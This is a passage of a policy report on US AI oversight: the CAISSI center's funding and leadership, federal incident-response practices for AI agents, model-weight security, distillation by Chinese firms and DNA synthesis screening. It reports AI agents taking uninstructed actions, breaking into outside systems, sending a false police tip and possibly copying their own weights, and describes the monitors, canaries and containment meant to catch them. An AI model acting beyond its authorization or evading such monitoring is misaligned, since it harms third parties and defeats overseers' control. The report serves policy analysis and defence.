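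In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry test it made with the center under a partnership that began in February 2025, when the center was still called the AI Safety Institute. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the test has 600 questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models, which answered correctly about half the time; the best scored around 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could serve a harmful purpose. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often as the danger increased and less often as the benefit increased, but they found no such pattern.

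DualChem suggests that a small government office can get useful tests built by working with a company. It also shows the limits of this approach, since Scale announced the overall results itself, and a member of Congress can't tell from an overall result for 30 models which company's safeguards are weakest.

### Money

Congress gave the center up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. The center also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, so IFP puts the center's operating budget at about $15 million. Officials arranged the loan before the renaming, for the narrower purpose of helping federal agencies assess and adopt AI safely.

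IFP went through the tasks in Lutnick's announcement and the AI Action Plan and estimated what each would cost. Its researchers consulted people at leading AI evaluation organizations and compared their figures with staffing at similar bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute. They arrived at two budgets. With $26 million a year, the center could run basic evaluations and write basic standards, but it would have to neglect many of its secondary tasks. Doing everything would take at least $84 million:

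| Work | Estimated yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards, coordinating with industry | $10.2 million |
| Bringing frontier AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Leadership and support staff, overhead, contracts and computing | The remainder, about $32 million |

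IFP assumes that each employee costs around $350,000 in total. At that rate, the center's $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing. IFP admits that a flat rate is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. IFP is also campaigning for a larger budget, which gives it a reason to read the list of tasks generously. But even if the $84 million estimate is much too high, the center would still be underfunded, because its present budget is less than even the $26 million version requires.

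The Associated Press puts the center's $10 million at about one-eighth of its UK counterpart's annual budget, although the leading American developers are far ahead of British ones. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million on AI evaluation if it devoted the same share of its government budget to it as Britain does.

Judging by appropriations, the security justification has not yet brought in more money. Congress had already allowed up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute in fiscal 2024, and the amount stayed the same after the center's name and mission changed. For fiscal 2027, the White House has requested $27 million, made up of an $11 million base and $16 million for rapid testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress at home and abroad. Officials wrote the request before Mythos came out. If Congress approves it, the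 center will have roughly a third of what IFP thinks it needs.

The Commerce Department could close some of the gap without Congress. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and IFP estimates that managers have discretion over around 70% of it. The small budget therefore also reflects the department's own choices. The Action Plan's recommendations to agencies are not legally binding, so they don't force those choices either.

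### Directors and the White House

The center has had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired them within days. Chris Fall took over, signed the May agreements and resigned in July after three months, leaving the center with no permanent head, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The director of NIST has been filling in while also running the rest of the institute.

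Control of the center has meanwhile been moving toward the White House. On October 12, 2026, the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials there. According to CNA's account of that story, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the three would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the center around the time of the April firing. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

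Four weeks later, two former government officials described a looser arrangement to the Associated Press. They said officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). All of these sources spoke anonymously. Their accounts differ on whether anyone would change jobs, but agree that the center was being brought closer to the White House.

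People who welcome the move expect the center to gain prominence and perhaps funding. Their view has some merit. When Mythos appeared, the White House had to assemble a task force in a hurry, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank executives to an impromptu meeting. The president's advisers would have been better prepared if the government's testers had been talking to them all along.

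Critics worry that political staff could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. If the center found a new American model as easy to hijack as DeepSeek's, an adviser whose job is to promote American leadership in AI would have a strong reason to hide the result, especially since a Chinese rival could quote it, while a career scientist at NIST would not. The halt in published evaluations makes the worry harder to dismiss, though it began before the reported move and no official has publicly explained it.

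The Associated Press calls the center "an independent division" of the Commerce Department, which overstates its independence. It is an office inside NIST, and a cabinet secretary rewrote its tasks in a press release. The same secretary could share control of it with the White House without asking Congress, and seems to have done so.

### The third name and the October 2026 practices

The latest renaming happened between September 29 and October 12, 2026. On September 29, Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the order covers official communications and non-statutory documents. By September 30 the institute had revised its general web page on AI, NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), and on October 12 a report in The Information used the center's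 new name, CAISSI. Unlike Lutnick's change in 2025, this one came with no new list of tasks.

On October 16, CAISSI released its first major publication under that name, written with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and other developers had disclosed incidents of their own.

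The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. The AI system is the source of the incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. The harm needn't involve hacking. An agent that made an unauthorized payment or moved machinery without permission would qualify. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

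The ten practices follow the course of an incident. To prepare, a company should:

1. limit what each agent can reach and build a way to stop it quickly
2. train staff through drills and agree on how to score an incident's severity

To detect trouble, it should:

3. monitor for unexpected activity
4. test the monitors themselves and secure them against tampering

During an incident, it should:

5. collect and keep the evidence, including the model's weights where investigators need them
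6. contain the activity and shut it down

Then, before letting agents resume work and in telling others what happened, it should:

7. check that the containment works
8. coordinate with the people and organizations affected
9. notify the government
10. share information with the public

The agencies tell companies to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They advise discarding computing environments after one use, allowing network connections only to approved addresses, and blocking channels through which agents could coordinate or copy model weights. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they also suggest placing canaries, which are bait that triggers an alarm if an agent touches it, in places the agent has no reason to access. They advise having senior managers approve the level of risk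 before a training run starts or resumes.

This is loss of control treated as a computer security problem, and it partly answers the objection that a security framing can't deal with dangers that have no enemy behind them. The agencies excluded cases where an outsider hijacks an agent with planted instructions or builds a backdoor into a model. The resulting actions count as instructed, so they aren't control incidents. By October 2026 agents had broken into real companies, so the risk easily met Lutnick's test of being demonstrable. Addressing it fit within the everyday work of protecting networks and required no claim about China.

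National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls the ten practices the first government effort to tell designers and deployers how to reduce the risks of AI agents. Their serious weakness is that companies can ignore all of them without penalty. Existing duties to report cyber incidents to CISA still apply, but companies can choose whether to share anything specific to an AI agent's behavior with CAISSI or the NSA.

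Recent delays show why that matters. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 unauthorized actions that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of one breach. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. The agencies advise telling the public "as early as feasible", where appropriate, and a company that takes three months can claim to have followed that advice.

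The same executive argues that the practices neglect victims because the agencies wrote them for AI developers, not for the companies an agent might attack. He sells security to such companies, and he overstates the point a little, since developers are supposed to coordinate with affected parties and give them a way to report problems. But he is right that a hospital or bank would learn little from the practices about spotting someone else's agent in its own systems.

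### Did the new name save the center?

The new name probably helped the center survive, though we can't know what would have happened in 2025 under the old one. Lutnick clearly disliked the language of safety, and a center that tests for weapons risks and measures Chinese models gave him something he could defend as his own. The center kept its place in NIST, its taskforce and its agreements with developers, and later made agreements with three more companies. The administration also gave it a role in the voluntary review that Trump ordered in June 2026.

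A rival explanation is that companies wanted the center and would have protected it under any name. MacKenzie credited industry support in 2025, and by August 2026 OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the center more money. Developers benefit from dealing with a single office that can bring in classified expertise and cannot punish them. If industry support was decisive, the center survived because it was harmless to the companies it tests, and talk of China did little to protect it.

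The renaming also weakened the center. Its mission no longer included individual rights or the authentication of AI-generated content, and its diplomats were now instructed mainly to resist other countries' rules. Its other troubles are harder to blame on the security framing. The budget was just as small under Biden, and high turnover could have happened in any administration. Secrecy and White House control fit the pattern that critics of securitization predict, but the public evidence doesn't establish why either happened.

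A law could settle some of this by defining the center's tasks and requiring it to publish, and members of Congress were trying to pass one before the center was first renamed. In 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, sponsored by Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, which would have written the AI Safety Institute into law. The House Science Committee approved a bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, to create a similar body called the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. Both bills relied on voluntary cooperation, and neither passed before that Congress ended in January 2025. Obernolte's choice of name suggests that some Republicans who supported the work were avoiding the word "safety" well before Lutnick did.

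Among more recent proposals, the EPIC Act, which IFP supports, would create a nonprofit foundation through which companies and philanthropies could support NIST's work, including hiring programs for the center. The foundation would bring in flexible money, perhaps some of it from the developers whose models the center tests, but it would not change the center's legal position. The House draft of the Great American AI Act goes further and would authorize $100 million a year, more than IFP's full estimate, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

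## Protecting model weights from theft

By testing a model without its safeguards, the Commerce Department's center learns roughly what a thief would gain by copying the weights. Preventing that theft fits the security framing better than any other measure, because one theft can damage both American competitiveness and public safety.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the nonprofit research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival who steals the weights avoids that expense and pays only to run the model, a cost RAND put at less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and can retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. People who worry only about China therefore have reason to support the same security rule as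 people who worry only about biological weapons.

Weights are also easier to guard than most AI secrets. The file can take up terabytes, so a large transfer is fairly conspicuous, and few employees need to read all of it. The techniques for building a model are much harder to keep secret. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal these techniques and notes that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of them. A company could guard its weights perfectly and still lose the knowledge that produced them. Abiri thinks this kind of loss is one of the ways a national lead erodes.

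### RAND's five security levels

For the 2024 report, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, national security agencies and the security industry, among others. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery, unpatched software and an armed break-in. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker remote control of a device. The experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each method would be for five classes of attacker, assuming the victim was an average technology company with basic defenses.

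RAND defined a security level for each class of attacker. If an attack method scored above 1 for a class, RAND put the defenses against it in that class's level. Each higher level also covers the attackers from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Protection, in general terms |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Passwords, antivirus software and other basic measures |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | Good corporate practice, such as prompt software updates and two-step login |
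| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Few copies of the weights, few people with access, and interfaces that prevent copying |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as major spy agencies | Only approved software on sensitive machines, and hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of these institutions | Isolated networks, specialized hardware and probably government help |

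RAND cautiously defines SL5, the top level, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most such operations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 attempt to turn the level into detailed requirements, describes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. The experts RAND consulted disagreed more about state attackers than about weaker ones. Many said that most of the major state operations they knew of had never become public, so the upper levels depend heavily on the experts' judgment.

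*Closing the AI Security Gap*, the most recent assessment, was written after Anthropic released Mythos in spring 2026. It puts frontier companies broadly at SL3, which means they could probably stop criminals and insiders but not a determined foreign government. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* puts OpenAI slightly above SL2 and Google DeepMind at SL2. Both assessments are outsiders' judgments, not audits. In August 2026 RAND published *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, a set of 262 controls that it thinks an organization could put in place within six to 12 months. The publication of this guidance suggests that some frontier developers were not yet securely at SL3.

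Anthropic's recent record gives some reason for doubt. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that an unauthorized group got access to Mythos Preview through a contractor in April 2026, on the day the company began a limited release. The group could use the model, which is less serious than copying its weights. A month earlier, Anthropic had accidentally exposed information about Mythos and the source code of its coding tool. But the company has also adopted some SL4 measures. It allows only approved programs to run, and it limits outgoing data, though through network settings rather than the hardware SL4 calls for.

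### What stronger security would cost

Protecting model weights from a foreign government would slow a developer down. Transformer's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race* reports that Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic said it would take "extreme" measures, which a company could hardly adopt in the near term while still developing AI quickly. A rule requiring this level of security (SL5) would therefore face the objection that it slows the US in its race with China, even though the rule's purpose would be to keep American models from China.

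Supporters can reply that a lead is worth less if a rival can steal it. Suppose the United States is *L* months ahead, and there is a probability *p* that China steals the newest model and erases the lead. The expected lead is then (1 − *p*) × *L*. If strong security prevents the theft but costs *d* months of progress, the lead is *L* − *d*. Security leaves the country further ahead whenever

*d* < *p* × *L*

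If the lead over China is eight months and security measures cause a two-month delay, they are worthwhile when the chance of theft exceeds 25%. An eight-month lead is plausible. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, cites experts who put China 7 to 10 months behind.

The calculation somewhat overstates the value of security, because no real defense reduces the chance of theft to zero, and a developer whose model is stolen can pull ahead again with its next one. But the calculation also counts only the lead over China. It leaves out the harm that a criminal group could do with stolen weights, which would justify some delay even if no country were racing.

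A company deciding for itself has reason to spend too little on security. It bears the full cost of a two-month delay, including customers lost to faster competitors, but the whole country shares the harm from a theft. This is the usual argument for a rule that binds every developer. *Closing the AI Security Gap* found no sign that the government would impose one.

### The 2025 export rule and the Action Plan

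In January 2025 the Biden administration's Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which was binding but short-lived. It restricted exports of advanced chips and of the weights of certain closed models. It covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold at which Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report. Training at that scale would take about four months on 25,000 chips that each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second. The rule exempted models with published weights.

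Under the rule, a company needed a license to send covered weights to many countries, and violating export law carries civil and criminal penalties. But the rule only covered where weights could go. It set no general standard for guarding them in American data centers, where a foreign spy would probably look first.

On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. According to the law firm Steptoe (2025), officials promised a less burdensome and more targeted replacement. The rule had been a national-security measure from the start, but Trump still opposed it because he thought it burdened American companies. The administration later returned to export law in June 2026, when it put controls on two models that Anthropic had already released.

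The Action Plan of July 2025 took a less demanding approach to preventing theft. Steptoe quotes its promise to "enable the private sector to actively protect AI innovations from security risks", including hackers and insiders. Under this wording, federal officials are supposed to help, and developers decide how much protection to buy. The passage sets no minimum level of security and no penalty for a company that stays at SL2.

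### From a security playbook to Section 6601

In June 2025, Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, and three colleagues from both parties had already introduced a more specific proposal in the House, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025). The bill would direct the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook" for preventing theft. One sponsor, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House's select committee on China, supported it because, he said in a statement quoted by MeriTalk, "the U.S. must win the AI race."

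In November, Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat, proposed their own version, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025*. A shorter provision, *Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), became law on December 18 as part of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026.

| | House bill, June 2025 | Senate bill, November 2025 | Section 6601, as enacted |
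|---|---|---|---|
| What the NSA must write | A playbook | Guidance | Guidance |
| Thieves it addresses | Foreign governments and other well-resourced actors | The same | Foreign governments |
| Model weights | Named | Named | Not named |
| Copying through public interfaces | Counted as theft | Counted as theft | Not mentioned |
| Government involvement in secure AI development | Must be studied | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
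| Reports to Congress | After 90 and 270 days | After 180 and 365 days | None |
| Public version | Required | Required | Left to the NSA director |
| Duties on developers | None | None | None |

The most ambitious part of the House bill was the study of government involvement. The NSA would have had to identify any security levels that were impossible to reach without a substantial federal role in developing or overseeing AI, and describe a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a highly secure government facility. The sponsors added that the request to identify those levels did not authorize any regulation, but the study could have given later supporters of a binding rule some official evidence.

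Both bills also defined the technology broadly, covering models that matched human experts at weapons science, hacking, "model autonomy", persuasion or self-improvement. The last three abilities worry researchers who study loss of control. Section 6601 refers only to advanced AI technologies, so the NSA can decide which of these abilities to consider.

Between June and December, the measure lost its deadlines, some of the thieves it addressed and its most far-reaching question. It never had any enforcement provisions. The changes diluted the measure in a sense, but the new justification didn't cause them, since the sponsors called the bill a security measure throughout. Ordinary bargaining over the text is a more likely explanation.

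The sponsors got a law in about six months, while the bills to write the AI Safety Institute into law had failed a year earlier. A measure against foreign spies that imposed no requirements on companies was evidently easy to fit into a defense bill. Its value depends on what the NSA writes, and Congress set no deadline. In March 2026 the agency issued guidance on the AI supply chain, which CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* summarizes. The supply chain is one of the subjects listed in Section 6601, but a developer trying to keep a foreign government from stealing its weights needs advice on much more.

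### Rules for the Pentagon and its contractors

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), another part of the same defense act, goes further for companies that work with the military. It requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for the AI systems the department acquires and to make contractors follow it through procurement rules. The framework must address theft, tampering, insider threats and supply chain risks, and it explicitly covers model weights. The strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, must offer protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems.

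Once the department writes those requirements into its contracts, they will bind the companies that sign, and a contractor that ignores them could lose the work. As with other funding conditions, a developer can avoid them by not taking military business.

How much the Section 1513 security rules protect the public will depend on whether they reach companies' commercial servers. The section covers an AI system "acquired by the Department of Defense" and its components. If a company sells the Pentagon the same model it sells to everyone else, guarding only the military copy would not protect the weights, because a thief could take them from the commercial servers. Strict officials could therefore insist on security for the commercial copy as well. But Congress also told them to tailor the rules narrowly to what each contractor does, and a company could cite that instruction to keep its commercial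 servers out of scope.

Congress also wrote a version of the race argument into the law. Before imposing requirements, the Secretary must consider the country's "technological leadership" and weigh any slowdown in AI development against the security benefits. A company that objects to an expensive safeguard can quote that clause. The instruction is reasonable, since safeguards can be expensive and slow development, but it shows how the same appeal to competition can get a rule passed and then weaken it.

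A companion provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), binds only the Defense Department. It required a department-wide AI cybersecurity policy within 180 days, or by mid-June 2026, and a report on existing practices by August 31. The policy must address attacks such as tampering, jailbreaks and model extraction (copying a model by querying it). Section 1513 required only a progress update by the same June date and set no deadline for the contractor rules, but it is the only one of these provisions that can impose security duties on a private developer.

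The proposals for fiscal 2027 mostly offer companies help. In August 2026 the Senate Intelligence Committee sent the full Senate an intelligence bill. Congress had included such a bill in the defense act in each of the two previous years. According to the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a three-year pilot would let the NSA's AI Security Center share threat information with frontier developers. The center would also give outside researchers a place to study AI security, including through pre-deployment tests of models.

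Another section of the intelligence bill could affect businesses more. It would require the Director of National Intelligence to analyze the risks of an AI technology export at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed it, so an exporter might wait three months for its license. Neither this bill nor the incident-reporting program in the House's defense bill would require a developer to reach a given security level.

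### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. It becomes a security issue when a competitor does it secretly, in violation of the owner's terms of service.

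Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly accused Chinese companies of extracting text from their models and asked the government to help stop it, according to Transformer. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA backed the accusation in a joint advisory. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens (pieces of words) from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew.

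The Chinese companies spread their requests across cloud platforms and resellers to avoid notice. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes a gray market of "transfer stations" that let them get around geographic restrictions and buy premium subscriptions in bulk. The companies also used prompts designed to reveal the hidden reasoning a model produces before it answers. The NSA, FBI and CISA concluded that distillation had narrowed the gap with American models and cut the Chinese companies' research and computing costs.

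They recommended three steps to American developers, none of them compulsory:

- watch for unusual accounts and patterns of use
- subtly alter the answers to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful for training
- share information with other developers, cloud platforms and resellers

Altering answers could harm ordinary customers. A hospital that sends thousands of similar questions might look like a distiller and get worse answers, and its staff would have no way of knowing.

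The developers' own conduct complicates their appeal for protection from China. In August 2026 Transformer described research on a flaw that exposed the full reasoning of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which the companies had tried to encrypt. The researchers thought this would make distillation substantially more effective. They found signs that the makers of two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, had used such reasoning, but called the evidence "suggestive but inconclusive". The companies had done nothing about the flaw since someone first reported it in May. If developers leave a known flaw open for months, their commercial interest in security isn't enough, and the case for a binding duty is stronger.

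Congress has done little so far to impose one. Both versions of the Readiness Act counted the "exploitation of public interfaces" as technology theft, which would have brought distillation into the NSA's guidance, but Section 6601 omits that definition. The pilot in the Senate's intelligence bill would help with the third recommendation by giving developers threat information.

Distillation also weakens the competitive case for guarding weights, because a rival can use it to narrow the gap without stealing them. It weakens the case based on misuse less, because a distiller still has to train its own model, which takes chips and skilled staff that a criminal group may well lack.

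### Does guarding the weights make a model safer?

Critics can fairly say that protecting weights from theft doesn't change how a model behaves for authorized users. A model whose weights are never stolen can still give a customer dangerous advice, or do damage during its developer's own tests, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

Security matters partly because a thief can retrain a stolen model, undoing the months a developer may have spent training it to refuse requests for help with biological weapons. The most dangerous models may also never be released. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says that companies keep versions without safeguards for research, along with some they have deliberately trained to misbehave to study the results. It argues that companies should protect these internal models first, with security at least strong enough to stop standard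 operations by leading spy agencies.

Limits on outgoing data make weights harder to steal, and they also make it harder for an AI agent to copy its own weights to an outside server. Such a copy would escape the developer's supervision much as a stolen one does. This is why the voluntary practices that three federal agencies published in October 2026 include blocking agents from copying weights. Supporters can therefore argue for weight security as protection against one route to loss of control, without mentioning China.

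But the overlap covers only copying, and an agent can do serious harm from inside its developer's data center, so security cannot replace testing. The two sometimes conflict. Developers hide a model's reasoning partly to make the model harder to distill, and a reader commenting on Transformer's article noted that this also keeps outsiders from checking the reasoning for safety problems. Government evaluators with special access could still examine it, but independent researchers generally could not.

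### The tension with open weights

If a stolen model endangers national security, publishing the same model would seem to do so too, because a Chinese company could download it. Steptoe reports that many people in the American national security community argue that open-weight models help adversaries catch up. Yet the Action Plan encourages open models and leaves the decision to release one "fundamentally up to the developer," so a company may publish weights that the government wants to help it protect from spies.

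Supporters of weight security can reconcile it with open release by restricting only dangerous models. RAND excludes models whose weights aren't critical to secure, and says that developers should decide whether to publish according to whether the risks justify controlling access. A developer could publish a small model that summarizes invoices but should keep a model closed if it can break into a power grid. On this view, a security rule for the most dangerous models would not affect most open releases. The export rule of January 2025 also spared open releases, by exempting published weights altogether.

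Advocates of open models can add that publishing a model helps the United States compete in a way that theft does not. American startups and universities can use a published American model, as can foreign companies that might otherwise build on a Chinese one, whereas a thief uses a stolen model in secret. This is a good argument for publishing models of ordinary ability, but a poor one for publishing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because any criminal group could then get it.

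Someone has to decide which models are too dangerous to publish, often with thin evidence. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 through April 2026. Developers followed all four of the paper's proposed practices for only one family, and none of them for most families. In August 2026 the White House reportedly planned to extend its AI framework to open-weight models once they reached Mythos's level of cyber capability. That would move the administration toward a danger threshold, although only for hacking.

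American rules also can't control what Chinese developers publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, estimated that Kimi K3 was about eight months behind the leading closed models in biology. Transformer reports that Kimi K3 refused 26.9% of hazardous biology requests, while the top closed models refused more than 90%. If open Chinese models stay about eight months behind, guarding American weights will delay the spread of dangerous abilities by months. Eight months could be enough to repair many of the software flaws that a new model can find, but it is very little time to develop and distribute a vaccine.

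## DNA synthesis screening as a biosecurity rule

A person who gets the design of a dangerous virus from an AI model still has to turn it into physical genetic material. Researchers usually buy custom DNA and RNA from specialist companies, and nucleic acid synthesis screening means checking those orders. The Biden and Trump administrations disagreed about most AI rules, but both made screening a condition of federal research money, and in November 2026 the Trump administration added serious penalties for noncompliance. The requirements apply to laboratories and DNA suppliers, not to AI developers.

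### How suppliers check an order

A customer sends a supplier the sequence it wants as a string of letters, one for each nucleotide, the chemical unit of DNA and RNA. The supplier compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks whether the customer looks suspicious. It then fills, delays or rejects the order, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains.

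Suppliers call a dangerous match a sequence of concern. They may still fill the order, because vaccine researchers have good reasons to order such material. According to Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, the supplier's staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before they decide. If a university known for its influenza vaccines orders part of a flu gene, the supplier can confirm that the laboratory exists and ship the order. If the same order came from an unknown company with a residential address, the supplier could refuse it and tell the FBI.

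In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* showed what could happen without the second check. Using an invented company name and the address of a London house, he ordered a 78-unit piece of the smallpox genome, which is about 185,000 units long. Scientists had helped him choose a fragment that was as harmless as possible. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, 2026) think suppliers probably took the story as a warning of what real misuse would do to their industry. In 2009 several suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common screening protocol.

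Membership is voluntary, and Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, calls the arrangement "largely an honor system". Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally loses a sale, so a company that skips it can take business from one that doesn't. Benchtop synthesizers add another gap because they make DNA in the buyer's laboratory without an order to a supplier, so the DNA goes unscreened unless the machine is built to screen it.

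### Why AI made screening more important

AI could give more people the knowledge to make a biological weapon, which would make it more important to stop them when they try to buy DNA. In GEN's *Open Letter* (June 2026), scientists and technology executives point out that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields. They also call the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed". One reason for caution is that chatbots often gave novices incorrect advice in a 2025 laboratory study, according to a review of the transcripts by SecureBio and RAND, summarized in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Newer models may well give better advice.

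AI can also make screening less reliable. Most screening software looks for a resemblance to known pathogens and toxins, and an AI design tool can change a protein's sequence while trying to preserve what the protein does. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025, *Science*) found that the screening software DNA suppliers were using could not reliably detect dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. After its makers patched it, the software detected, on average, about 97% of the designs most likely to still work. The researchers didn't make any of the proteins, so the study can't show how many would have been harmful.

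A rule that only told suppliers to compare orders with a fixed list would therefore become outdated. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) give the same warning in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. Somebody has to keep testing the screening software against new designs, and no federal rule assigned this job to anyone until November 2026.

### Three federal texts compared

The first federal screening requirement grew out of Biden's order on AI, Executive Order 14110. The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), released that April by the White House science office (OSTP), says that screening "helps manage the risks of AI". The framework put the duty on buyers, so from April 26, 2025, researchers with federal life-science funding were to buy only from suppliers that declared they followed it. A laboratory could comply by finding such a declaration on the supplier's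 website, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2025).

The suppliers could choose their own software. At first they had to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *Providers*, 2025). A stricter stage was due on October 13, 2026. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, suppliers would then check stretches of 50 nucleotides, look for sequences known to cause harm even if they did not come from a listed organism, and try to detect short pieces that a buyer could join into something dangerous.

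Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which made the framework's status uncertain. On May 5 he signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research, and gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The new order calls for screening that is "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" (quoted by EBRC, a consortium of engineering biologists, 2025). Biden's officials had used the same three adjectives in their release a year earlier. The new order also required proposals for legislation within 180 days, which ARI welcomed in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) as a way to reach buyers who receive no federal money.

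The Action Plan followed in July. Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* notes that the plan's funding and enforcement provisions mirror those of the May order. The plan also tasks OSTP with bringing government and industry together on a way for suppliers to share data about potentially malicious customers. That would help with split orders, in which a customer buys parts of a dangerous sequence from different companies so that no single company sees the whole.

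| | Framework, April 2024 | Order, May 2025 | Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason given | Managing the risks of AI | Safety and security of biological research | Biosecurity, within a plan to win the AI race |
| Who has the duty | Recipients of federal life-science funding | Recipients of federal funding | All institutions with federal funding for scientific research |
| What they must do | Buy only from suppliers that follow the framework | The same, under a revised framework | Use suppliers that screen sequences and verify customers |
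| Proof that a supplier screens | The supplier's own declaration | Screening must be "verifiable" | Something stronger than "voluntary attestation" |
| Enforcement | A condition of funding | Stronger enforcement, to be written into the revision | Mechanisms to be created |
| Privately funded buyers | Outside | Outside, pending proposals for legislation | Outside |

All three texts rely on funding conditions, so private customers, and suppliers that sell only to them, can ignore the texts. Such customers are a significant minority. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA are federally funded. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives an estimate that about 25% of human pathogen research in the United States is done without federal funds.

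### Fifteen months without a revision

OSTP's revision was due in early August 2025 and appeared on November 5, 2026. Specialists disagreed about what applied in between. Epstein and his RAND colleagues write that the May 2025 order revoked the funding requirements. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* says the 2024 framework stayed in place until officials revised it. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry*, written in spring 2026, treats all the federal guidance as voluntary.

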